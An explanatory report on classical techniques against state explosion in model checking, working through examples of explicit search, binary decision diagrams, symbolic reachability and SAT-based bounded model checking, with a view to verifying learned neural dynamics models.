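# Classical techniques against state explosion in model checking, and what they can do for learned neural dynamics models

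## What is state explosion, and why does it defeat exhaustive search?

Model checking is a method for verifying hardware and software. A program called a model checker takes a mathematical model of a system and a precise statement of what the system must never do, or must eventually do, and searches every state the model can reach. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that lead there. If it finishes without finding one, the statement is true of the model for every input and every order of events. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France introduced the method in the early 1980s. Chip makers now use it routinely, and engineers also apply it to communication protocols and device drivers.

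Exhaustive search is attractive because it leaves nothing out. The older way to get this assurance was to prove programs correct by hand. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, that even a short program might need a long proof. Testing takes less work, but it covers only the runs that somebody thought to try. In his doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Model Checking*, McMillan (1992) checked the cache protocol of a commercial multiprocessor and found errors that random simulation would have been very unlikely to find.

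Exhaustive search has to cover every state, and the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables or components in the system. This growth is called the state explosion problem, and most model checking research since the 1980s has been aimed at getting around it.

### A lock, searched by hand

A transition system is a set of states, some of them initial, with a relation that fixes which state can follow which. Take two processes that share a lock. Each process is idle (I), waiting for the lock (W), or in its critical section (C), the stretch of code that only one process at a time may run. The lock is free or busy. A state of the whole system lists all three facts, for example (W, I, free), so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The system starts in (I, I, free), and at each step one process makes one move:

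- an idle process starts waiting;
- a waiting process, if the lock is free, makes it busy and enters its critical section in a single move;
- a process in its critical section frees the lock and goes idle.

We want to check that the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time. This is a safety property, a claim that the system can never reach a bad state. Here the bad states are (C, C, free) and (C, C, busy). Model checkers usually take such claims in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. In this notation the property is G¬(C1 ∧ C2), which means that at every moment, C1 and C2 are not both true.

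A breadth-first search can check every reachable state. It starts from the initial state, finds every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, and so on, skipping any state it has already visited.

| Steps from the start | States met for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | (I, I, free) |
| 1 | (W, I, free), (I, W, free) |
| 2 | (C, I, busy), (W, W, free), (I, C, busy) |
| 3 | (C, W, busy), (W, C, busy) |
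| 4 | none |

From (C, W, busy), the only possible move is for process 1 to free the lock, which gives (I, W, free), a state already found in step 1. Likewise, (W, C, busy) leads only to (W, I, free). Step 4 therefore finds no new states, so later steps can't either, and the search ends. The eight states in the table are the reachable set, the set of all states that some run from an initial state can visit. Neither bad state is among them, so the property holds.

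Suppose the lock is faulty, so that a waiting process first checks it and, if it is free, moves to a position R, from which it later makes the lock busy and enters without checking again. The search then reaches (W, W, free), (R, W, free), (R, R, free), (C, R, busy) and finally (C, C, busy). Together with the two opening moves, this path is a counterexample, which is a run from an initial state to a bad one. It takes six steps, and no shorter counterexample exists because breadth-first search moves outward one step at a time. Clarke and his co-authors remark that some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples.

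(Some properties say instead that something good must eventually happen, such as a waiting process getting the lock. Even the correct lock fails that one, since process 1 can go round its cycle for ever while process 2 waits. A counterexample of this kind is a loop. Safety properties are enough for the questions that follow.)

An invariant is a condition that is true in every reachable state, so "not both critical" is an invariant of the correct lock. We can prove an invariant without listing states by showing that it holds at the start and that no move can break it. A condition that passes both tests is called inductive. "Not both critical" fails the second test because it is true of (C, W, free), and from there process 2 can enter its critical section. The system never reaches (C, W, free), but the condition alone does not exclude that state. A stronger condition, that the lock is busy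 exactly when one process is critical and free exactly when none is, does exclude it. No move can break this stronger condition, and it implies "not both critical".

*Protocol Validation*, a 1991 textbook chapter on communication protocols, uses an argument of this type on a message protocol whose sequence numbers can grow without limit. The protocol has infinitely many reachable states but only four kinds of move, so a proof has four cases to check. However, somebody has to come up with the right condition, and the chapter concludes that manual proofs break down on large protocols, where people need them most. Search doesn't require anyone to find such a condition, but it does require memory.

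### How the numbers grow

The lock had 18 combinations because three small numbers multiply to 18. In general, n components with m states each have mⁿ combinations, so a counter of n bits has 2ⁿ states. A circuit with 32 one-bit registers, enough to store a single integer in most programming languages, has 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion. In the lecture slides *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) applies the same count to ordinary software and hardware. An array of ten 32-bit integers has 2³²⁰ states, roughly 10⁹⁶, and the first-level cache of one processor core has about 2⁵¹²⁰⁰⁰.

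The reachable set is often far smaller than the set of all combinations, but it still grows exponentially. With n processes on the same lock, there are 2 × 3ⁿ combinations, of which (n + 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ are reachable.

| Processes | Combinations | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 118,098 | 6,144 |
| 20 | about 7 billion | about 11.5 million |
| 30 | about 4 × 10¹⁴ | about 17 billion |

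With thirty processes, the lock rules out all but one in every 24,000 combinations, but 17 billion remain. Increasing the number of processes to thirty only requires changing one number in the program text.

*Protocol Validation* gives the example of a protocol with two processes, each with 100 states and five local variables that can take ten values. The protocol also has two message queues, each with five slots, that carry ten kinds of message. The variables contribute 10¹⁰ combinations, the processes 10⁴ and the queues about 10¹⁰, for a total of about 10²⁴ states. Even under the optimistic assumption of one byte and one microsecond per state, searching the full space would need 10¹⁵ times the memory of any machine of the day and about 10¹¹ years, though the arithmetic gives nearer 4 × 10¹⁰ years. The reachable part of a relatively small protocol is more manageable, and the chapter estimates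 it at 10⁵ to 10⁹ states.

### What explicit search could hold

An explicit search, or explicit enumeration, stores each state separately. It keeps one collection of states whose successors it still has to compute and another of states it has already processed. The search order affects only the size of the first collection. If every state has two successors, a breadth-first search may hold 2ⁿ waiting states after n steps, while a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up, holds about n. The second collection fills the memory because it ends up containing every reachable state, whatever the order.

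Around 1990, the limit on a full search was the machine's memory divided by the size of a state. With one to ten million bytes of memory and ten to a hundred bytes per state, *Protocol Validation* puts that limit at about 10⁵ states. *Bounded Model Checking Using Satisfiability Solving*, by Clarke, Biere and colleagues, gives the general limit of the early tools as under a million states, which for a circuit means around twenty latches (one-bit memory elements), since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The best reported systems handled about 10⁸ reachable states, according to *Symbolic Model Checking* by Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992). *Protocol Validation* also mentions 10⁸, but for partial searches, which examine only a fraction of the states and so can find errors but cannot prove that there are none.

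Hardware has improved enormously since then, but this has helped exhaustive search less than one might expect. A large server with a terabyte of memory can store 10¹⁰ states at a hundred bytes each. That is a hundred thousand times the 1991 figure, but it only allows for about seventeen more one-bit registers. Faster search has a similarly limited effect. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) describes a checker that runs on graphics processors, in which many blocks of 512 threads scan one shared table for states whose successors are still missing, and cites speedups of hundreds of times over the best conventional tools. A 500-fold speedup allows for about nine more registers. The 32-register circuit can be searched today, because a table with one bit per state takes half a gigabyte. For 64 registers, the same table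 would take more than two billion gigabytes.

### Why no method can always win

Complexity theory rules out any algorithm that avoids the counting in the general case, under an assumption that nearly everyone in the field accepts.

The time needed to check a state graph grows only in proportion to the graph's size, as Clarke and colleagues note in their Turing lecture. But the checker receives a circuit or a program instead of the graph, and a description with n variables and some compact formulas may represent 2ⁿ states. For systems described this way, deciding whether a bad state is reachable is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can solve the problem using an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes, and that every other problem solvable within such a memory limit translates into it in polynomial time.

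Explicit search uses a lot of memory, but reachability is still in PSPACE because another procedure can decide it while storing very little. To check whether state t is within 2ᵏ steps of state s, the procedure tries every state u as a halfway point, and checks whether u is within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps of s and t is within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps of u. Each of those checks splits in the same way. A shortest path never needs more than 2ⁿ steps, so the splitting goes about n levels deep. Each level stores only a few n-bit states, so the total memory is on the order of n² bits. The running time is impractically long because the procedure works out the same facts many times.

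The other half of the result is that reachability is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory. For a program that runs in limited memory, a state consists of the memory's contents and the program's current position in the code. Each step changes a small part of the state by a fixed rule, so short formulas can describe the transitions. Whether the program ever prints "yes" is then a reachability question. A method that answered all reachability questions quickly would therefore solve every PSPACE problem quickly, making PSPACE equal to P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but hardly anyone expects them to be equal.

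Better compression does not eliminate state explosion either. The first major advance on explicit search was the binary decision diagram, a compressed graph for a Boolean function, which took Burch and colleagues past 10²⁰ states on suitable systems. On other systems the diagrams grow exponentially, and for years it was not known whether a different data structure could avoid this. *The size of BDDs and other data structures* proves that any representation of sets of states must blow up on some systems if it allows a polynomial-time test of whether a given state is in the set.

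However, a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solvable in many practical cases, and the best evidence for this comes from a related problem. A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or reports that there are none. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Yet in the same lecture, Clarke and colleagues call the gain in the power of solvers over the preceding fifteen years "phenomenal" on problems that occur in practice. An SMT solver (for satisfiability modulo theories) extends the idea to formulas that also involve numbers. Given x > 2, y > 1 and x + y ≤ 3, it reports that no values satisfy all three.

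Both kinds of solver are useful here because a formula can represent a transition relation. Such a formula, T(s, s′), is true exactly when state s′ can follow state s. To test whether every transition preserves a condition, the solver searches for a state s that satisfies the condition and a successor s′ that does not. For "not both critical" in the lock example, the solver would return a pair such as (C, W, free) followed by (C, C, busy). For the stronger condition, it would show that no such pair exists, without listing any reachable states.

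State explosion can therefore be overcome only for particular systems. Clarke and colleagues describe the progress since 1981 as progress on special types of system that are common in practice. Burch and colleagues explain that systems with many components often have a regular structure, which makes the state graph less complicated than the number of states would suggest. This report examines one technique at a time to test the claim that every success against state explosion depends on some specific structure in the system, and that a technique stops working where that structure is missing.

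The definition of a transition system does not depend on where the transition relation comes from, so a neural network trained to predict the next state of a robot arm or a video game from the current state and an action is a transition system too. Its states are the lists of numbers it takes in and puts out. Its initial states are whichever starting points we care about, and s′ can follow s if the network outputs s′ given s and some permitted action. It has a reachable set like any other system, and a safety property means the same thing as it did for the lock: no run from an initial state reaches a bad one.

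## How do binary decision diagrams represent huge sets of states?

A model checker can store the set of reachable states as a description instead of a list. For example, the sentence "the lock is busy exactly when one process is critical and free exactly when none is" covers all 17 billion reachable states of the lock with thirty processes. A program that can compute with such descriptions can process a whole set of states in a single operation, and the computation this takes depends on the size of the description. This approach is called symbolic model checking.

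The approach needs a description that a computer can work with efficiently. Logical formulas are compact, but every set has many formulas, and deciding whether two formulas describe the same set is as hard as the SAT problem. In *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), Bryant proposed the binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that evaluates a Boolean function through a series of yes-or-no tests, always in the same order. Similar graphs already existed, and Bryant added the fixed order. In *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long trace the use of BDDs in model checking to autumn 1987, when McMillan, then a graduate student, realised that they could also represent transition relations. Coudert, Berthet and Madre independently had the same idea, for testing whether two circuits behave alike.

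### From a decision tree to a diagram

The function f = (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) is 1 when a and b are both 1 or c and d are both 1. A decision tree for f tests a, then b, c and d, going left when a variable is 0 and right when it is 1. Each path ends in a leaf that gives the value of f. The tree has 15 test nodes and 16 leaves. From left to right, the leaves are 0001 0001 0001 1111, which is the truth table of f, so the tree doesn't save any space yet.

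Two rules shrink the tree without changing the function. If two subgraphs are equal, keep one and redirect every arrow to it. If both branches of a test lead to the same place, remove the test. We apply the rules from the bottom up:

1. The 16 leaves merge into two, a 0 and a 1.
2. Of the eight tests of d, three lead to 0 either way and two lead to 1 either way, so all five go. The other three are identical and merge into one.
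3. Of the four tests of c, three lead to 0 when c is 0 and to the test of d when c is 1. These merge into one. The fourth, which belongs to a = b = 1, leads to 1 either way and goes.
4. Of the two tests of b, the one under a = 0 now leads to the test of c either way, so it goes. The one under a = 1 stays.

Four tests are left:

| Test | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|
| a | c | b |
| b | c | leaf 1 |
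| c | leaf 0 | d |
| d | leaf 0 | leaf 1 |

Now test the variables in the order a, c, b, d. The same rules leave six tests:

| Test | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|
| a | c₁ | c₂ |
| c₁ | leaf 0 | d |
| c₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
| b₁ | leaf 0 | leaf 1 |
| b₂ | d | leaf 1 |
| d | leaf 0 | leaf 1 |

The size of a binary decision diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests its variables. For the function (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ … ∨ (aₙ ∧ bₙ), a diagram that keeps each pair together in the order has 2n test nodes, while one that puts all the a's before all the b's has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. With two pairs, the difference is only 4 nodes against 6, but with twenty pairs it is 40 against 2,097,150.

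This is because each level of the diagram needs a separate node for every different function that can remain once the earlier variables have values, except functions that don't depend on the next variable. After a complete pair, only two functions can remain, because either f is already true or the remaining pairs decide it. If all the a's come first, each combination of their values leaves a different function of the b's.

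The lock also has a good variable order. Each process has one bit for "critical" and one for "waiting", and the diagram tests the lock bit first, then each process's two bits in turn. If the lock is free, no process may be critical. If it is busy, the only relevant fact about the processes already tested is whether one was critical. The diagram of the reachable set then has 3n + 1 tests for n processes, or 91 for thirty.

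### One diagram for each function

Once the variable order is fixed, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram. The proof in McMillan's thesis is by induction on the number of variables. Suppose two reduced diagrams represent the same function. Both must start with the first variable on which the function depends, because a reduced diagram has no useless tests. Their 0-branches represent the same smaller function, and so do their 1-branches. By induction, the corresponding branches are equal, so the diagrams are equal.

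This property, called canonicity, makes sets very fast to compare. A BDD program keeps all its diagrams in one shared store and never creates the same node twice. Two sets of states are then equal exactly when their diagrams start at the same node, so the program only has to compare two memory addresses, however large the sets are. A set is empty exactly when its diagram is the leaf 0.

Set operations work directly on the diagrams. The union of two sets corresponds to "or" and their intersection to "and". To combine two diagrams f and g, Bryant's algorithm takes the earliest variable that either tests, solves the problem once with that variable at 0 and once with it at 1, and joins the two results with a new test of that variable. Each smaller problem pairs one node from f with one from g. The algorithm stores each answer, so it never solves more than |f| × |g| problems, where |f| and |g|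 are the numbers of nodes. Two diagrams of a thousand nodes each take at most about a million steps.

Building a BDD can't always be easy, because it also solves a SAT problem. A formula can be made true exactly when its diagram is something other than the leaf 0. Each operation can produce a diagram as large as the product of its two inputs' sizes, so a long series of operations can end in a diagram of exponential size. Burch and colleagues claim only that BDDs perform well on certain useful classes of functions, and say that the evidence has to come from experiments.

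### Searching with whole sets

With T(s, s′) and the initial states I as BDDs, the breadth-first search from the lock example becomes a short computation on formulas:

- R₀ = I
- Rᵢ₊₁(s′) = Rᵢ(s′) ∨ ∃s (Rᵢ(s) ∧ T(s, s′))

The part that begins with ∃s ("there is a state s such that") is the image of Rᵢ, the set of all states that can follow a state in Rᵢ. The model checker computes it by taking the "and" of Rᵢ and T and then removing the current-state variables. To remove a variable v from a formula, it sets v to 0 in one copy and to 1 in another and takes the "or" of the two. It then renames s′ to s and adds the image to Rᵢ. The search ends when Rᵢ₊₁ and Rᵢ are the same diagram.

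Consider a counter that runs 0, 1, 2 and back to 0, stored in a high bit x and a low bit y. The value 3, where x = y = 1, is the bad state. The circuit sets x′ to y, and sets y′ to 1 only when both bits are 0:

T = (x′ ↔ y) ∧ (y′ ↔ (¬x ∧ ¬y))

The search starts with R₀ = ¬x ∧ ¬y. In the first iteration, conjoining R₀ with T forces x′ = 0 and y′ = 1, so the image is ¬x ∧ y. Its union with R₀ is R₁ = ¬x.

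In the second iteration, conjoining R₁ with T gives ¬x ∧ (x′ ↔ y) ∧ (y′ ↔ ¬y). Setting y to 0 gives x′ = 0, y′ = 1, and setting it to 1 gives x′ = 1, y′ = 0. The image is therefore the set of states in which exactly one bit is 1, and its union with R₁ is R₂ = ¬(x ∧ y).

| i | Rᵢ | States | Tests in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¬x ∧ ¬y | 00 | 2 |
| 1 | ¬x | 00, 01 | 1 |
| 2 | ¬(x ∧ y) | 00, 01, 10 | 2 |
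| 3 | ¬(x ∧ y) | 00, 01, 10 | 2 |

A third iteration adds no states, so the search stops. The intersection of R₂ with the bad set x ∧ y is the leaf 0, so the counter never reaches 3. From R₀ to R₁, the set doubled in size while its diagram shrank. The second iteration computed the successors of two states in one operation. With forty more bits that can take any value, that operation would have computed the successors of about two trillion states.

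The order of the variables matters for T as well. A register that keeps its value contributes the constraint v′ ↔ v for each of its bits. For a 32-bit register, putting each v′ next to its v gives a diagram with 96 tests, while putting all the current bits before all the next bits gives about 13 billion. Model checkers therefore interleave the current and next bits.

Symbolic search advances one step per iteration, so it needs 2ⁿ − 1 iterations to reach the last value of an n-bit counter that goes through all its values. Burch and colleagues describe iterative squaring, which needs only about n rounds because it computes the pairs of states up to two steps apart, then four, then eight. They add that the diagrams for these sets of pairs are in many cases too large to be practical.

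The search can also run backwards. *Efficient BDD Algorithms for FSM Synthesis and Verification* defines the pre-image of a set A as ∃s′ (T(s, s′) ∧ A(s′)), the set of all states that can move into A in one step. Taking pre-images repeatedly, starting from the bad states, answers the same safety question. But the search may pass through states that the system never reaches, and this can take a lot of computation, as McMillan found with one of his circuits.

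### The pipeline experiment

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a three-stage pipeline, a circuit that, like a processor, works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. For each instruction, the circuit reads two operands from a file of four registers, performs an operation on them and writes the result back. A bypass path lets the next instruction use a result before it reaches the register file, and a stall signal marks cycles with no instruction. The model includes all the data as well as the control logic.

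They checked that an instruction leaves the right result in its destination register. Because an instruction takes three cycles to complete, the property compares register contents at different times. Unless the pipeline stalls, the destination register three cycles from now must hold the result of applying the operation to the values in the source registers two cycles from now.

The register width ranged from 1 to 12 bits, and the circuit could do exclusive-or, addition or both. At 12 bits it has about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. If each bit of width adds seven stored bits, four in the register file and three between the stages, the 8-bit pipeline has about 6 × 10²⁰ reachable states. Even at nine bytes per state, a server with a terabyte of memory could list only about one five-billionth of those states. For the 8-bit exclusive-or version, the BDD of the transition relation had 42,000 nodes,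 and the check took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60, a 1980s desktop workstation.

The number of states grew exponentially with the number of bits per register, but the running time grew polynomially, and the number of nodes in the transition relation eventually grew in proportion to the number of bits. Burch and colleagues attribute this to the variable order, which grouped the variables by bit position. Only a fixed number of signals, the control bits and the carry of the addition, pass from one group to the next.

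The experiment covers one family of simple circuits, and both operations suit BDDs because exclusive-or treats each bit position separately and addition passes a single carry to the next. Adding exclusive-or to the addition pipeline roughly doubled the transition relation, a manageable increase. Burch and colleagues warn that a multiply instruction or a barrel shift (which moves a word by any number of places in one step) would quickly make the diagram unmanageable, because the amount of information passing between bit positions would no longer be constant.

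### Never building the whole transition relation

For large circuits, the transition relation itself is often the diagram that doesn't fit in memory. In a synchronous circuit, where all registers change together on a clock signal, it is a conjunction with one part for each register bit:

T = T₁ ∧ T₂ ∧ … ∧ Tₙ, where Tᵢ says that vᵢ′ has the value that the circuit computes for bit i.

Each Tᵢ may be small even when their conjunction is huge. Burch, Clarke and Long showed in 1991 that a model checker can keep the parts separate and conjoin them with the current set of states one at a time. This usually takes more time, but it lets the checker handle bigger designs.

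With early quantification, the checker can remove each current-state variable as soon as none of the remaining parts contain it, since ∃v (A ∧ B) equals (∃v A) ∧ B whenever B doesn't contain v. If all the current-state variables had to stay until the end, keeping the parts separate would help little, because the diagram would contain every current-state variable and half of the next-state ones halfway through.

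In a shift register, for example, every bit takes the old value of its left neighbour, so T₂ is v₂′ ↔ v₁, T₃ is v₃′ ↔ v₂ and so on. After conjoining T₂, the checker can remove v₁, because no other part mentions it. Each step adds one variable and removes one, so the intermediate diagrams never have more than n + 1 variables. If instead every next-state bit depends on every current bit, as in a fully connected layer of a neural network, the checker cannot remove any variable until it has conjoined the last part, and the diagrams grow to 2n variables. Early quantification therefore works only when each next-state bit depends on just a few current bits. The order of the parts also matters, and NuSMV, a symbolic model checker, searches for an order that lets it remove variables early.

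Systems in which one process moves at a time are easier to split. Their transition relation is a disjunction, "process 1 moves or process 2 moves or …", and ∃ always distributes over "or". NuSMV computes the successors for each process separately and takes the union, without building T. McMillan measured the effect on a ring of circuit cells that pass a token to give one user at a time access to a resource. Each extra cell multiplied the number of reachable states by about ten, but with the split relation, storage grew only linearly with the number of cells. Most of the savings came from storing the transition relation in less space.

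Splitting an asynchronous system can, however, make the diagrams of reachable states larger. Suppose that n independent processes each switch between 0 and 1, and all start at 0. If any number of them may move together, every state is reachable after one step, and the diagram is just the leaf 1. If only one moves at a time, the states reachable after k steps are those with at most k ones, and the diagram has to record how many ones have appeared so far at each level. Its size can then reach the order of n², even though the processes are independent. In McMillan's ring, the running time accordingly grew as the fourth power of the number of cells when only one part of the circuit could change at a time, and as the third power when several parts could change at once.

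Within a few years of the pipeline experiment, researchers at Carnegie Mellon used such refinements to verify systems with more than 10¹⁰⁰ states. Combining BDDs with abstraction later made it possible to verify even larger systems. In their *Handbook of Model Checking* chapter, *BDD-Based Symbolic Model Checking*, Chaki and Gurfinkel (2018) describe the technique as one of the most celebrated breakthroughs in formal verification.

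### When diagrams stay small

Burch and colleagues attributed their success to the regular structure of the circuits, and left open which models BDDs can handle efficiently. McMillan's thesis gives a partial answer in terms of a circuit's wiring.

Put the gates and inputs of a circuit in a line, and cut the line at some point. Some wires cross the cut forwards, from the earlier part to the later one, and some may cross it backwards. Let w_f be the largest number of forward wires at any cut and w_r the largest number of backward wires. If the circuit has n inputs and the BDD tests them in the order of the line, then the BDD has at most

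n · 2^(w_f · 2^(w_r))

nodes. Berman had proved the case with no backward wires in 1989.

The bound follows from counting leftover functions. With no backward wires, the part before the cut affects the part after it only through the w_f forward wires. These carry at most 2^(w_f) combinations of values, so at most that many distinct functions can be left over, and the level has at most that many nodes. Backward wires raise the bound because the forward signals then depend on the backward ones. The earlier part then contributes a function from w_r bits to w_f bits, and there are 2^(w_f · 2^(w_r)) such functions. With three forward wires, the bound is 8 nodes per input with no backward wires, 64 with one, 4,096 with two and about 17 million with three.

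To apply the bound to a transition relation, McMillan adds inputs for the old and new value of each register and a chain of gates that checks them one after another. This adds only one forward wire. For circuits with a fixed width in both directions, the BDD of the transition relation then grows linearly with the number of inputs and registers. This covers the token ring and the pipeline's adder, whose bit positions share only a carry. A similar result holds for circuits laid out as a tree with few wires across each branch, but the bound is polynomial.

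The bound does not cover the sets of states that the search produces, and their diagrams can become very large even when the diagram for the transition relation is small. McMillan's example is a circuit that reads in a binary number, keeps one copy unchanged and rotates another by one place at a time. The wiring is simple, but the reachable states are the pairs of numbers in which one is a rotation of the other, and no variable order gives that set a compact diagram. A serial multiplier, which adds one shifted copy at a time, has the same problem.

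Sometimes the explosion happens only among states the system never visits. McMillan also verified a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several clients may use a shared connection. A single token moves from cell to cell, and a client whose request has lasted for a full round gets priority. At first, proving that the arbiter eventually grants every lasting request took twice as long with each added cell. The checker was searching all states, including impossible ones with several tokens. In those states the tokens could form any bit pattern, so the set amounted to the rotation function again. When McMillan computed the reachable states first and restricted the search to them, the time grew only quadratically. He thought that circuits generally tend to be well behaved on the states they can reach.

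### Functions with no small diagram

Some functions need a BDD of exponential size in every variable order. The best-known example is integer multiplication. Bryant proved in 1991 that the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers is such a function.

The proof relies on the fact that a multiplier must handle every possible shift. If only two bits of the second factor are 1, the product is the sum of two shifted copies of the first factor, and the middle bit depends on the carries from adding them. For any order of the first factor's bits, cut in half, some choice of the two shifts lines up many bits from before the cut with bits from after it. The values read before the cut then leave exponentially many different functions of the remaining bits. No single order works for all the shifts. Addition always pairs the same bits, so an order that keeps each pair together works.

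This lower bound applies to the multiplication function itself, so neither a better circuit nor a better BDD program avoids it. Any transition relation that contains a full multiplication of two state variables has the same problem. Beame and Liew (2019) still call it a notorious open problem to find a method that verifies a wide variety of integer multiplier designs without exponential resources.

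Like multiplication, most Boolean functions have no small diagram. There are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n variables, since each of the 2ⁿ rows of the truth table can be 0 or 1. In a diagram with N tests, each test has at most n choices of variable and about N² choices for where its two branches lead, so there are at most about (n · N²)^N such diagrams. For 40 variables, there are about 2^(1.1 × 10¹²) functions but at most about 2^(7 × 10¹¹) diagrams with up to ten billion tests. Almost every function of 40 variables therefore needs more than ten billion tests, whatever the variable order.

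The textbook *Models of Computation* proves that most Boolean functions also need circuits of exponential size. A function with a small BDD always has a small circuit, because each test in the BDD can be replaced by one small gate ("if v then this, else that"). The converse is false, since multiplying two n-bit numbers takes only about n² gates but requires a BDD of exponential size.

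## How does bounded model checking turn the search into a satisfiability problem?

A symbolic search with BDDs has to build a diagram for every set of states it computes, and some sets have no small diagram. A counterexample with k steps takes far less space, because it is a single run of k + 1 states from an initial state to a bad one. Bounded model checking (BMC) describes all runs of up to k steps in one formula and gives it to a SAT solver, which looks for a run that reaches a bad state. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced the method in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. AI planning researchers had already used SAT solvers similarly, to look for plans with a limited number of steps.

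### The formula

Let P be the condition that every reachable state should satisfy, so that a bad state is one where P is false. The formula for bound k is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

Each sᵢ is a separate copy of the state variables. The formula requires that s₀ is an initial state, that each state can follow the one before it, and that at least one of the states is bad. Any values that make the formula true give a counterexample state by state. If there are no such values, no run of up to k steps reaches a bad state.

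The model checker starts with k = 0 and increases k until the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time. The first counterexample it finds is therefore as short as possible. For the faulty lock, it would find no counterexample for k = 0 to 5, then find the six-step run at k = 6.

Writing out the copies of T is called unrolling. The tutorial by Clarke and colleagues unrolls a two-bit counter that runs through 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its low bit a flips at every step, and its high bit b flips whenever a is 1, so T is (a′ ↔ ¬a) ∧ (b′ ↔ (a ⊕ b)), where ⊕ is exclusive-or. The counter starts at 0, and the bad state is 3. For k = 3, the formula is the conjunction of these lines:

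| Part | Constraint | Values it forces |
|---|---|---|
| I(s₀) | ¬a₀ ∧ ¬b₀ | a₀ = 0, b₀ = 0 |
| T(s₀, s₁) | (a₁ ↔ ¬a₀) ∧ (b₁ ↔ (a₀ ⊕ b₀)) | a₁ = 1, b₁ = 0 |
| T(s₁, s₂) | (a₂ ↔ ¬a₁) ∧ (b₂ ↔ (a₁ ⊕ b₁)) | a₂ = 0, b₂ = 1 |
| T(s₂, s₃) | (a₃ ↔ ¬a₂) ∧ (b₃ ↔ (a₂ ⊕ b₂)) | a₃ = 1, b₃ = 1 |
| Some state is bad | (a₀ ∧ b₀) ∨ (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂) ∨ (a₃ ∧ b₃) | true, because of the last pair |

The last column gives the counterexample 0, 1, 2, 3. For k = 2, the row for T(s₂, s₃) and the pair (a₃ ∧ b₃) are missing. The remaining pairs are all false, so no assignment satisfies the formula.

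The counter has no inputs, so the solver has no choices to make. A circuit with ten input bits has 2²⁰⁰ possible input sequences over twenty steps, and the formula for k = 20 covers all of them. The formula's length is proportional to k and to the size of the circuit's description, regardless of the number of states. A multiplier therefore has a fairly short BMC formula, even though it has no small BDD. Replacing the SAT solver with an SMT solver extends the same construction to systems whose states contain numbers.

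### How the solver searches

Most SAT solvers take a formula as a list of clauses that must all be true. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Circuits are easy to translate into clauses if the output of every gate gets its own variable. For example, the gate c ↔ (a ∧ b) becomes the clauses (¬c ∨ a), (¬c ∨ b) and (c ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b). Any gate with two inputs needs at most four clauses of at most three literals each.

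The solver then alternates between choosing and deducing. It picks a variable and gives it a value, and then looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false, since the last literal in such a clause has to be true. Each value it deduces this way may force others. If a clause ends up with no true literal, there is a conflict, and the solver has to undo a choice. Take these four clauses:

1. ¬x₁ ∨ x₂
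2. ¬x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₅
3. ¬x₂ ∨ x₄
4. ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄

Suppose the solver has set x₅ to 0, then chosen values for forty variables that don't appear here, and then set x₁ to 1. Clause 1 forces x₂ = 1, clause 2 forces x₃ = 1 and clause 3 forces x₄ = 1, which makes clause 4 false. Tracing the deductions back shows that only the choices x₁ = 1 and x₅ = 0 caused the conflict. The solver records this as a new clause, ¬x₁ ∨ x₅.

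A solver that doesn't learn could run into the same conflict for each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of the forty other choices. With the new clause, x₁ becomes 0 as soon as x₅ is 0. The solver can also jump back to its choice of x₅ instead of undoing the forty other choices one at a time. The survey *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) credits such jumps with first letting solvers handle tens of thousands of variables, in the mid-1990s.

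The solver also chooses which variable to try next as it runs. Chaff, a solver released in 2001, counts how often each variable occurs and gives more weight to recently learned clauses, so it focuses on recent conflicts. This was about ten times faster on average than an earlier strategy that recounted the unsatisfied clauses before each choice. A BDD needs a fixed variable order to stay unique, but a SAT solver only has to find one solution or show that none exists. It can therefore use a different order in each branch, and nobody has to find a good order beforehand.

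The solver doesn't store the states it has visited either. It keeps the formula, the current values and the learned clauses, and it can discard learned clauses to save memory. Biere and colleagues tested this in 1999 on a multiplier, using the SATO solver. When SATO kept only very short learned clauses, it used at most about a megabyte and took 23,970 seconds in total. When it was allowed to keep much longer ones, it used up to 31 megabytes and took 22,578 seconds. Although the solver can run in little memory, its running time can still be exponential and is hard to predict.

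### The early experiments

For their first tests, Biere and colleagues chose designs on which BDDs were known to do badly. One was a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by adding shifted copies of one of them, one copy at a time. They checked that each of its sixteen output bits agreed with that of a multiplier that works in a single pass. Checking bit i, counting from 0, needs a bound of i + 1. They compared their tool with two versions of SMV, McMillan's BDD-based model checker, run with a hand-chosen variable order. The faster version took 25 seconds for bit 0 and 1,741 seconds for bit 7, and it needed more than a gigabyte of memory for bit 8. Their own tool, using the PROVER solver, checked all sixteen bits in a total of 1,066 seconds with at most five megabytes.

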